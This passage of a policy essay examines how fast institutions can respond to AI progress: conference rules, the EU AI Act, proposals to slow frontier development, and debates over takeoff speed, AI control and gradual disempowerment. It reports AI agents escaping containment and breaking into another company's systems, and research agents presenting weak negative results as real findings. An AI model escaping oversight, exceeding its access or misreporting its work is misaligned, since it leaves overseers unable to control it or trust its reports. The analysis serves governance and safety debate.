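STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules much faster. AI had made it far easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problems. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes concerns about too many submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. STOC's previous two editions had received about 800 submissions each. At ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, submissions had tripled in a year to 60,000.

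STOC's 99-member programme committee debated the options and voted, and the conference's steering committee approved the result. Authors may now submit at most five papers each. They must put their names on the papers, agree to have them published and record a video explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI but must disclose how. The new rules were public by September 2026, for a deadline of 2 November. The requirement to name authors reversed a policy of anonymous submission that STOC had adopted only in 2023, according to *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026).

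STOC could act quickly because the people who wrote the rules understood the problem, would apply the rules themselves and could enforce them by rejecting a paper. Mistakes also do little harm. The committee calls its rules experiments and plans to keep only those that work. An author who needs an exception can email the chair, and one who dislikes the rules can submit somewhere else.

It is too early to say that STOC has a working remedy. Its public list shows 1,665 submissions, more than twice the usual number and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been more without the limit of five papers per author, but the limit doesn't stop a large number of new authors from submitting. The videos may work better, because they test understanding directly. Fortnow and Gasarch worry that the videos will disadvantage people who aren't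 native English speakers, and that the limit will hurt students whose supervisors write many papers. A longer consultation might have dealt with some of these problems.

FOCS, STOC's sister conference, is taking more time. According to Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey*, it discussed possible changes at a meeting on 9 November and then opened a non-binding survey that runs until 4 January 2027. FOCS will be able to see how STOC's experiment went before it settles its own rules. Even a small body can have good reasons to wait, especially if a similar one has gone first.

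### How much slowness a legislature needs

Legislatures can borrow some of STOC's methods. They can give a new rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless it works, and let a specialist body adjust the details every year. The AI Act already does some of this adjustment through its codes and delegated acts. But legislatures can't copy STOC's informality. STOC can reject a paper after a short review, while a regulator that may fine a company 3 per cent of its turnover has to show the company the evidence and hear its defence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the EU's procedures for this took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power to impose fines.

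Slowness also has advantages. Consultation lets people who will live under a law point out its mistakes before it applies to them, and companies and voters are more likely to accept rules that their representatives have debated in public. Delay can also improve a law's timing. If the EU had finished the Act within 18 months, it would have passed a law with no chapter on general-purpose models a month before ChatGPT appeared, and then had to start again.

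But taking 40 months to pass the Act did not prevent its two most visible problems. Lawmakers set deadlines for high-risk systems before the standards existed, and they wrote a research exemption without anticipating that a model under test might break into another company's systems. Longer debate in 2022 would probably not have revealed the second problem, because nobody had yet seen it happen. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it is a reason to prefer laws that lawmakers can correct quickly over laws they have tried to perfect in advance.

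The phase-in period is the easiest place to save time. Developers needed time to prepare for new safety duties, but much less time to answer questions about models they already had. The EU could have let the Commission demand information from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and still waited until 2026 to fine developers for breaking the other rules. The AI Office would have needed staff sooner. Even in 2026, only 40 of its 140 people worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. But it could have asked about Mythos Preview in April and, before any agent escaped, about how companies contained their test models.

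## Proposals to slow frontier development so that institutions can catch up

The EU could have shortened its response lag by phasing in its AI Act faster. In 2026, AI companies, their employees and some members of Congress instead proposed lengthening the response window by slowing AI progress. Supporters usually call this "pacing". Most of their proposals concern frontier models (the most capable at any given time), especially the use of those models to build their successors.

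In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared institutions struggling to keep pace with AI to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day just to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. At that point, Amodei proposed giving government more power. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. By the autumn he also wanted to slow frontier AI development.

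### From preparing to slow down to a speed limit

The first large public appeal came on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

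In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked for tools to have ready if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter has no trigger or enforcement mechanism. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request but thinks the signatures matter more as evidence that many people inside the companies expect automated research to accelerate soon and are frightened by it.

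Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training because its agents had escaped, an incident the company had disclosed a week earlier. Sam Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down immediately. Amodei thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's had been, but more capable, might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

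Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as banks sometimes have supervisors working alongside their staff. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

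He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous AI. Current models do show the problems researchers need to study, and he thinks an extra year or two to work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This supports the view that time during a takeoff is more useful than time before it.

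*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block releases, training and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

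Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could later extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants a limited rule because AI has helped to build AI for years in harmless ways, such as writing code to filter training data, and banning all of it would be absurd. His law would explicitly cover internal use, which would avoid the dispute over the research exemption in the EU's AI Act.

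### Promises and prohibitions

Companies had already set some limits for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

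METR's estimates show that such a threshold is hard to apply, because whether Anthropic has reached 2 depends on the method used. The condition about causes is also unclear, as it doesn't specify whether the extra research compute in Tadepalli's analysis counts as an effect of AI. Anthropic makes the first judgement on both points, and it has a commercial interest in not crossing the threshold.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. It also promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not adequately safeguard. It had begun monitoring the whole working process of its Astra model and had added an alignment test before wider internal use.

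The promise covers only the far end of the range that Amodei describes. If one person still approves each generation, the process is not fully autonomous, however little that person understands. OpenAI's remedy is also milder than Amodei's. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September OpenAI called for American-led international standards for measuring how much research AI does by itself, deciding which automated processes need immediate human review, and reporting incidents. OpenAI specified that these would not be licences or approval requirements. It went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's plan, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

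Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the definitions would cover existing systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) a priority for the next Congress. That ban would face the problem Amodei's waiting period is meant to solve, since every leading developer already uses AI to improve AI.

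| Proposal | Trigger | Who acts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | None yet | US government and other countries | None yet |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | Developers, with an agency setting the length | Law, with embedded evaluators |
| Amodei's power to block | Unacceptable risk to the public | US government | Orders, after a set procedure |
| Anthropic's threshold | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic | Its own policy |
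| OpenAI's statement | Fully autonomous RSI that is not yet safe | OpenAI | Its own policy |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence or its listed precursors | Congress and a new department | Legal prohibition |

### How much time a 90-day wait would buy

If a developer builds a much stronger model every six months and needs each one before it can start on the next, a 90-day wait after each model stretches the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. The effect is larger when the cycle is shorter. If the developer needed only two months per model, the same wait would cut the pace by 60 per cent.

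A waiting period lengthens each round of AI improvement without changing the gain it produces, so people have more time to notice that something is wrong. Delayed neutrons had a similar effect in Fermi's reactor. This makes a waiting period a sensible precaution for someone who is unsure whether a fast takeoff is coming. It slows progress most when AI contributes a lot to research, and only slightly when AI contributes little.

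The calculation leaves out any work done during the wait. In practice, the company's staff would keep working with the previous model, so they would lose only the extra progress the new model would have made possible. If research goes m times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w months delays the next model by w × (1 − 1/m) months.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Cycle with a 90-day wait | Cut in pace |
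|---|---|---|
| No work possible with the old model | 9 months | 33% |
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 7 months | 14% |
| 1.2 times | 6.5 months | 8% |

A company could also avoid the waiting period by releasing its improvements in small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the one before. To prevent this, an agency would have to compare each model with the last one that went through the waiting period.

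In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a 60-to-90-day wait would delay automation, generously assuming that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. The median estimates were a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research and about three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The distributions are very wide, but both medians are well below the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

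Whether a few months matter depends on the institution. The next table uses the earlier example of a danger that, at the old pace of AI progress, would arrive two years after its first clear warning. It assumes that AI now progresses twice as fast and that the wait produces the full one-third cut. The eight-month lag matches the EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act.

| | No wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
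| Speed multiplier | 2 | 1.33 |
| Response window | 12 months | 18 months |
| Legislature that needs three years | 24 months late | 18 months late |
| Agency that needs 15 months | 3 months late | 3 months to spare |
| Legislature that needs eight months | 4 months to spare | 10 months to spare |

The wait changes the outcome only for the agency. Developers would have to slow to a third of their current speed to give the slow legislature enough time. With a six-month cycle, that means waiting a year after each model. If the wait added only two to five months, as Lifland's figures suggest it might, even the agency could be a month late.

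Delays of 90 days per generation add up if the danger is several generations away. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six generations remain once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six such delays would total almost 18 months, minus the time saved by whatever progress staff made with older models while waiting.

The law would also have to pass through the same slow legislature it is meant to help. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) therefore asks the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with independent checks. The signatories don't regard the agreement as a replacement for legislation, but they ask for it because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

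### Why companies find it hard to slow down alone

A company that waits while its rivals carry on may lose customers and investors without making the world much safer. Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

Anthropic's own commitments show the pressure not to slow down. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, points out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and that Anthropic had just gone public. Häggström, a mathematician who thinks developers should stop altogether, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. Over the six model generations he considers,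 the waits would add 12 weeks in total.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security during the delay, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout a takeoff, would delay full research automation by about two weeks.

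The six-week slowdown barely delayed dangerous AI, but it allowed a lot of security work. A slowdown can therefore be worthwhile even if it hardly changes when a danger arrives, as long as people use it to fix a specific problem, although a legislature can't benefit in the same way from two weeks.

Foreign developers are harder to include in a slowdown than domestic ones. The five months between Mythos Preview and China's GLM-5.3 are a rough measure of the American lead. If US companies cut their pace by a third and Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would disappear after 15 months. With the two-thirds cut that the three-year legislature needs, it would disappear after seven and a half months. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because followers learn from the leader and might slow down too.

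Amodei concludes that developers should slow down but not stop. He considers a pause infeasible and also undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, including tighter controls on chips. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

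Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than the United States could slow down without losing its lead. He would pause AI research now, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. His position depends on China being willing to make a deal and on both sides being able to verify it, while Amodei's depends on a year or two being enough.

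Slowing development also hinders defence. Pachocki, quoted by Willison (2026), said the strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was the need for AI that can defend against other AI, but he added that this must not excuse recklessness. A 90-day waiting period partly addresses his argument, because it restricts only work on future models' capabilities. A company could still use its newest model to repair software or study safety during that time.

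### The case against extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan published the most systematic objection in May 2026, before any of these plans existed. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies could sell. They identified three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts activity because of harms that are expected but not yet seen, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order. They did not rule out such measures, but argued that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be.

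Amodei's plan clearly has the first mark, because nobody has lost control of a self-improving AI, although OpenAI's escaped agents give the fear some basis. The second fits misuse much better than loss of control. A developer is one step removed from the crime when a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, but nobody is more directly responsible than the developer when its own agents break into another company. The third does not apply if Congress passes the plan as an ordinary law, though it would if a president imposed a waiting period by decree.

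Their second argument is that a defence that relies on a single chokepoint is brittle. Nuclear controls work to some extent because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Even so, they have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent, since its core techniques are widely known. If governments relied on keeping powerful models away from the public, one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo their work, and the damage would be worse if they had neglected resilience in the meantime.

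Rivals may eventually get round a slowdown, which is a good reason not to treat it as the only defence. This matters less if the aim is to gain time, because a temporary measure can succeed before rivals get round it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that evaluations before release could give defenders longer to prepare. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also paired duties for developers with public investment in resilience, which makes sense because resilience takes time to build.

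Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that the first restrictions would lead to broader ones. If the first rules failed, governments might restrict models that anyone can download, require approval for each release or limit where researchers may travel. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance which further powers they would oppose.

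A 90-day waiting period answers that challenge better than the power to block a model, because everyone can see when it ends. But Amodei would let an agency extend the period substantially, and he sets no maximum. Blocking a model requires someone to judge that its risk is unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but Lifland doubts that disputes are avoidable while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. Lifland still supports the power to block, because he trusts companies even less to weigh public risks against their own profits.

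### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. A leading company might welcome rules that slow its rivals or only rich companies can afford to follow.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar suspicion, although he supports regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed changing the pace of development, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Unlike Sacks's charge, which counts against having the rules at all, Karpf's is an objection to letting Amodei write them.

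Several features of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm they caused. The 90-day waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, arguably Anthropic at the time, and a smaller company with a weaker model could use that period to catch up.

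The greater danger is in the details that Amodei leaves open. Someone has to define "significantly greater capabilities", license the testers and decide what embedded evaluators may publish. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed how much that last decision matters. If the law let companies remove evidence in the same way, the public would have to trust that the speed limit was being enforced. An independent agency with its own technical staff would be a better safeguard than any judgement about Amodei's motives.

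### A target that both camps might accept

Narayanan has suggested that the closed research loop, in which AI carries out the whole research process without people, is a better target for regulation than training compute thresholds. His position is close to that of Amodei and OpenAI, who both single out fully autonomous recursive self-improvement as the thing to prevent.

A compute threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act is easy to check, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as better algorithms make models more capable with the same compute. It also applies equally to a large model that recommends films and one that designs its successor. A rule limited to the closed loop, in which AI systems design their successors, would cover the activity that could outpace institutions without restricting other developers.

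A restriction on AI-driven self-improvement would be harder to enforce. Lorica asks what would count as AI-driven, and a company could assign an employee to the process just to click "approve". Regulators would need to know whether the people involved understood the work and ever rejected any of it. OpenAI's proposed standards for measuring autonomous research would help, as would evaluators inside the company.

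A more serious limitation of a ban on closed loops is its timing. It would not have prevented Anthropic's recent acceleration, which came while people still ran the research. A waiting period would apply earlier, because it covers any use of a much stronger model to improve the next one. The ban might satisfy someone who mainly fears runaway self-improvement, but someone who thinks institutions are already falling behind would also need the waiting period or a limit on compute for AI research, which Lifland prefers.

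In their November restatement, Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time to shape a technology's effects. But they are discussing people who resist the adoption of AI, and the same essay criticises those who treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Kapoor and colleagues could support a delay that gave hospitals and software maintainers time to prepare, and still object to one that governments kept extending because no one had used the time.

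Developers would give up little under a rule against closed loops in late 2026, because AI agents still do badly at open-ended research. Such a rule is easier to agree on now than it will be once closed loops work, because every company that has one will then know how much it stands to lose.

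## The 2025 joint statement and the disputes that speed does not settle

The two camps had looked for common ground before the pacing debate began. In July 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor and the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. The participants tried to find a strongly held disagreement about the next few years and failed. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it with him until it matched their views. Asterisk published the statement that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement.

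The first is that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, which could do virtually everything people can. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to other tasks. When AI automates part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, "but not dramatically so". METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace while people still directed the research, which is some evidence against that prediction. *AI 2027* had allowed for this in a footnote, which predicts that AI will stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

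The second point is that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, though they think their framework might still help if strong AGI came gradually. The two camps agree on what a sudden arrival would mean, but they still dispute whether a laboratory could produce one.

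### How the shared forecasts have fared

Both camps expected AI to outscore experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might outscore experts on every benchmark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their main 2025 models, without tuning for each test. This forecast included ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that people find easy. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

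ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test set-up and 99.9 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses that reasoning when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings.

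*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent by December, again only with the special set-up. The winning score in the competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 had risen from 24 to 91 per cent in a year.

Keeping a model's reasoning is a general memory feature that gives no hints about the puzzles, so this part of the forecast can fairly count as fulfilled, at least a year before the end of 2027. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that performance depends on both the model and the software around it. But it shows that developers can sometimes close such a gap in weeks.

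The camps disagree more about what high benchmark scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, because benchmarks measure the real work badly. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but considers it smaller. It treats some tests, such as one on research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

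Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for that gap directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which reports the two case studies in which reviewers scored AI's research 2 and 1 out of 6. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 worth of access to AI models and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the paper then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

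The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed similar research directions to those of the original authors. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws along the way, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A second model, working on one of the questions with different software, made nearly all the same mistakes.

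This is useful evidence that AI can be excellent at parts of research and still produce poor research. But the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, also have a public position to defend, though the team released the reviews for others to check. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with better models.

The forecast about everyday tasks is almost impossible to get wrong. Neither camp would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't accidentally book one to London or claim that a failed booking had succeeded. OpenAI's and Meta's personal agents now attempt such errands, but their error rates aren't public.

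A much riskier forecast was that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about covering every link of a network exactly twice with loops. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

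The Riemann proof involved substantial human guidance. Alpöge steered the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). OpenAI credits the cycle double cover proof to its model. Mathematicians had posed both problems decades or more earlier, so AI didn't have to decide what was worth proving.

The forecast has failed in mathematics more than two years early, or come very close, if solving a famous problem counts as discovery. But if independent discovery includes choosing the question and judging whether the answer is good, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were still well short of it. Either way, both camps underestimated how soon AI would solve major problems whose answers can be checked. Agreement between rival camps is therefore weak evidence for a forecast about AI, even when one camp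 expects very fast progress.

### Measures that suit either forecast

The policy agreements don't depend on these forecasts. Both camps think developers should have to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors should test AI systems during training as well as at the end. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They also want governments to hire people with the technical knowledge to follow the industry. Both agree that no current AI should have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

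They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would cause an explosion. Even if they are right, the information governments would need to watch for one, such as trends in AI's abilities and reports of safety incidents, would be worth having.

The broad wording made agreement easier, but it leaves open who appoints the auditors and whether companies can redact their findings, as Anthropic did with METR's. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that even the measures both sides support would be very hard to carry out. They argued that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for more radical ones.

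### Control without alignment

AI is aligned if it behaves according to people's values and expectations. Control means preventing serious harm even from AI that is not aligned. Both camps agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety therefore depends on control, which they think people can achieve without solving alignment. In the guide, they add that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

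Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering and computer security. Auditors check a system before and during its use. Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs, which limits the damage a misaligned system can do.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In the *AI 2027* ending that humanity survives, a mediocre control system helps people gain enough time to find something better. But the group expects control to fail against systems much more capable than the people watching them. It compares the problem to running a spy agency, which needs good computer security but also has to make sure its own officers aren't working for the enemy.

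This dispute is about how capable AI becomes. A method that can't restrain a greatly superhuman system will fail whether that system arrives in two years or twenty, although a slower takeoff gives people more time to improve the method. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a bad sign for the optimists, because containment failed against systems that were far from superhuman at most things. Better engineering may prevent a repeat, but "not particularly hard" now looks like an underestimate of the difficulty.

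Speed matters more to Narayanan's argument than the guide suggests. In the guide, he and Kapoor did not treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a crux, because the limits they rely on lie outside the AI system. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as RSI occurs. By September, he was warning that full RSI could end human control. He wrote that people don't have to approve every task, but the process needs enough points at which they can check what AI is doing.

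These statements are consistent if the economic and safety arguments are separate, as the guide suggests. Full RSI need not be a crux for how quickly AI changes medicine, but it is a crux for whether control lasts, because it could remove the people who check AI's work.

### Losing control slowly

A slow takeoff does not guarantee that people stay in control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow adoption but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that earlier technologies helped people carry out their own ideas, whereas AI can replace the thinking itself. That change could be unprecedented even if it took decades.

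Paul Christiano described how such a change might go wrong in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI is best at pursuing measurable goals, but much of what people care about is hard to measure. A police force could use AI to reduce reported crime without making anyone safer, and a company could use it to raise profits on paper without creating value. As AI takes over more decisions, the measured results keep improving while people lose the ability to understand or correct what is happening. In a second, more abrupt version, some systems learn to seek influence, and a crisis such as a war leads to a breakdown from which people can't recover.

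Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do those jobs better and more cheaply, competition pushes organisations to replace people, who then lose the bargaining power that came with being needed. The process also spreads from the economy to government, because companies that no longer depend on workers could spend their profits lobbying for laws that make states less dependent on people.

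Slow diffusion does not protect against this harm, because the harm occurs through diffusion. The joint statement describes the spread of AI through the economy as generally good, since people benefit from it and learn about AI's strengths and weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that the same spread could become dangerous without any single adoption decision being a mistake. There may also be no clear warning from which to measure how long institutions have to respond, because each step looks like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

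Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have plenty left to do, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. Those jobs will keep real power only if organisations can retain people who slow them down and still compete. Retired people offer some reassurance, because they do little paid work but still have a lot of political influence through voting. However, they live in states that still depend on other people's labour, so their position doesn't show how voters would fare if that dependence ended. A slow takeoff would at least give voters time to protect their position while they still have the power to do so.

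Christiano now puts more emphasis on a fast takeoff. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control, which contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such AI needs long contact with the world.

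### Four combinations of speed and control

These arguments involve two separate questions, how fast takeoff will be and whether outside controls will hold. Outside controls are the limits that people and the physical world put on AI, such as permissions, laws, human approval and the time an experiment takes. They hold if they still work however good AI's design becomes. The table shows which governance programme each combination of answers favours.

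| | Outside controls hold | Outside controls fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Sectoral governance and resilience, with laws that lawmakers can correct as they learn | Measures that keep people necessary: human decision-makers in government, wide ownership of AI's profits, regular checks on how far institutions still depend on people |
| **Fast takeoff** | Evaluators inside AI companies, emergency powers agreed in advance, waiting periods between models | A ban on closed research loops, a verified international slowdown, alignment research before anyone builds stronger systems |

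Narayanan and Kapoor mostly expect a slow takeoff in which controls hold. They claim that their approach would also work if AI improved itself quickly, though Narayanan's September warning makes an exception for full recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* predicts a fast takeoff and argues that controls would fail without alignment. Kulveit and colleagues show how controls could fail slowly.

As long as controls hold, a faster takeoff mainly means that institutions have to act earlier. If controls fail, institutions need a different kind of remedy, because better inspection of hospital software, for example, would not help citizens whose government no longer needs them.

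The two questions are related, because a fast takeoff gives people fewer chances to notice that a control has failed. The extent to which speed explains the dispute therefore depends on what each side expects at a given speed. In the following example, which uses invented figures, an optimist and a pessimist estimate the chance that controls fail.

| | If takeoff is slow | If takeoff is fast | Overall, with a 20% chance of fast takeoff | Overall, with a 50% chance of fast takeoff |
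|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| Pessimist | 40% | 80% | 48% | 60% |

If the optimist thinks a fast takeoff has a 20 per cent chance and the pessimist thinks it has a 50 per cent chance, their overall estimates of the chance that controls fail are 7 and 60 per cent, a gap of 53 percentage points. If both accept a 50 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, the gap is still 50 points, and if both accept 20 per cent, it is 41. Their disagreement about speed would explain the whole gap only if they agreed on how likely controls are to fail at each speed.

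### What people would still dispute at an agreed speed

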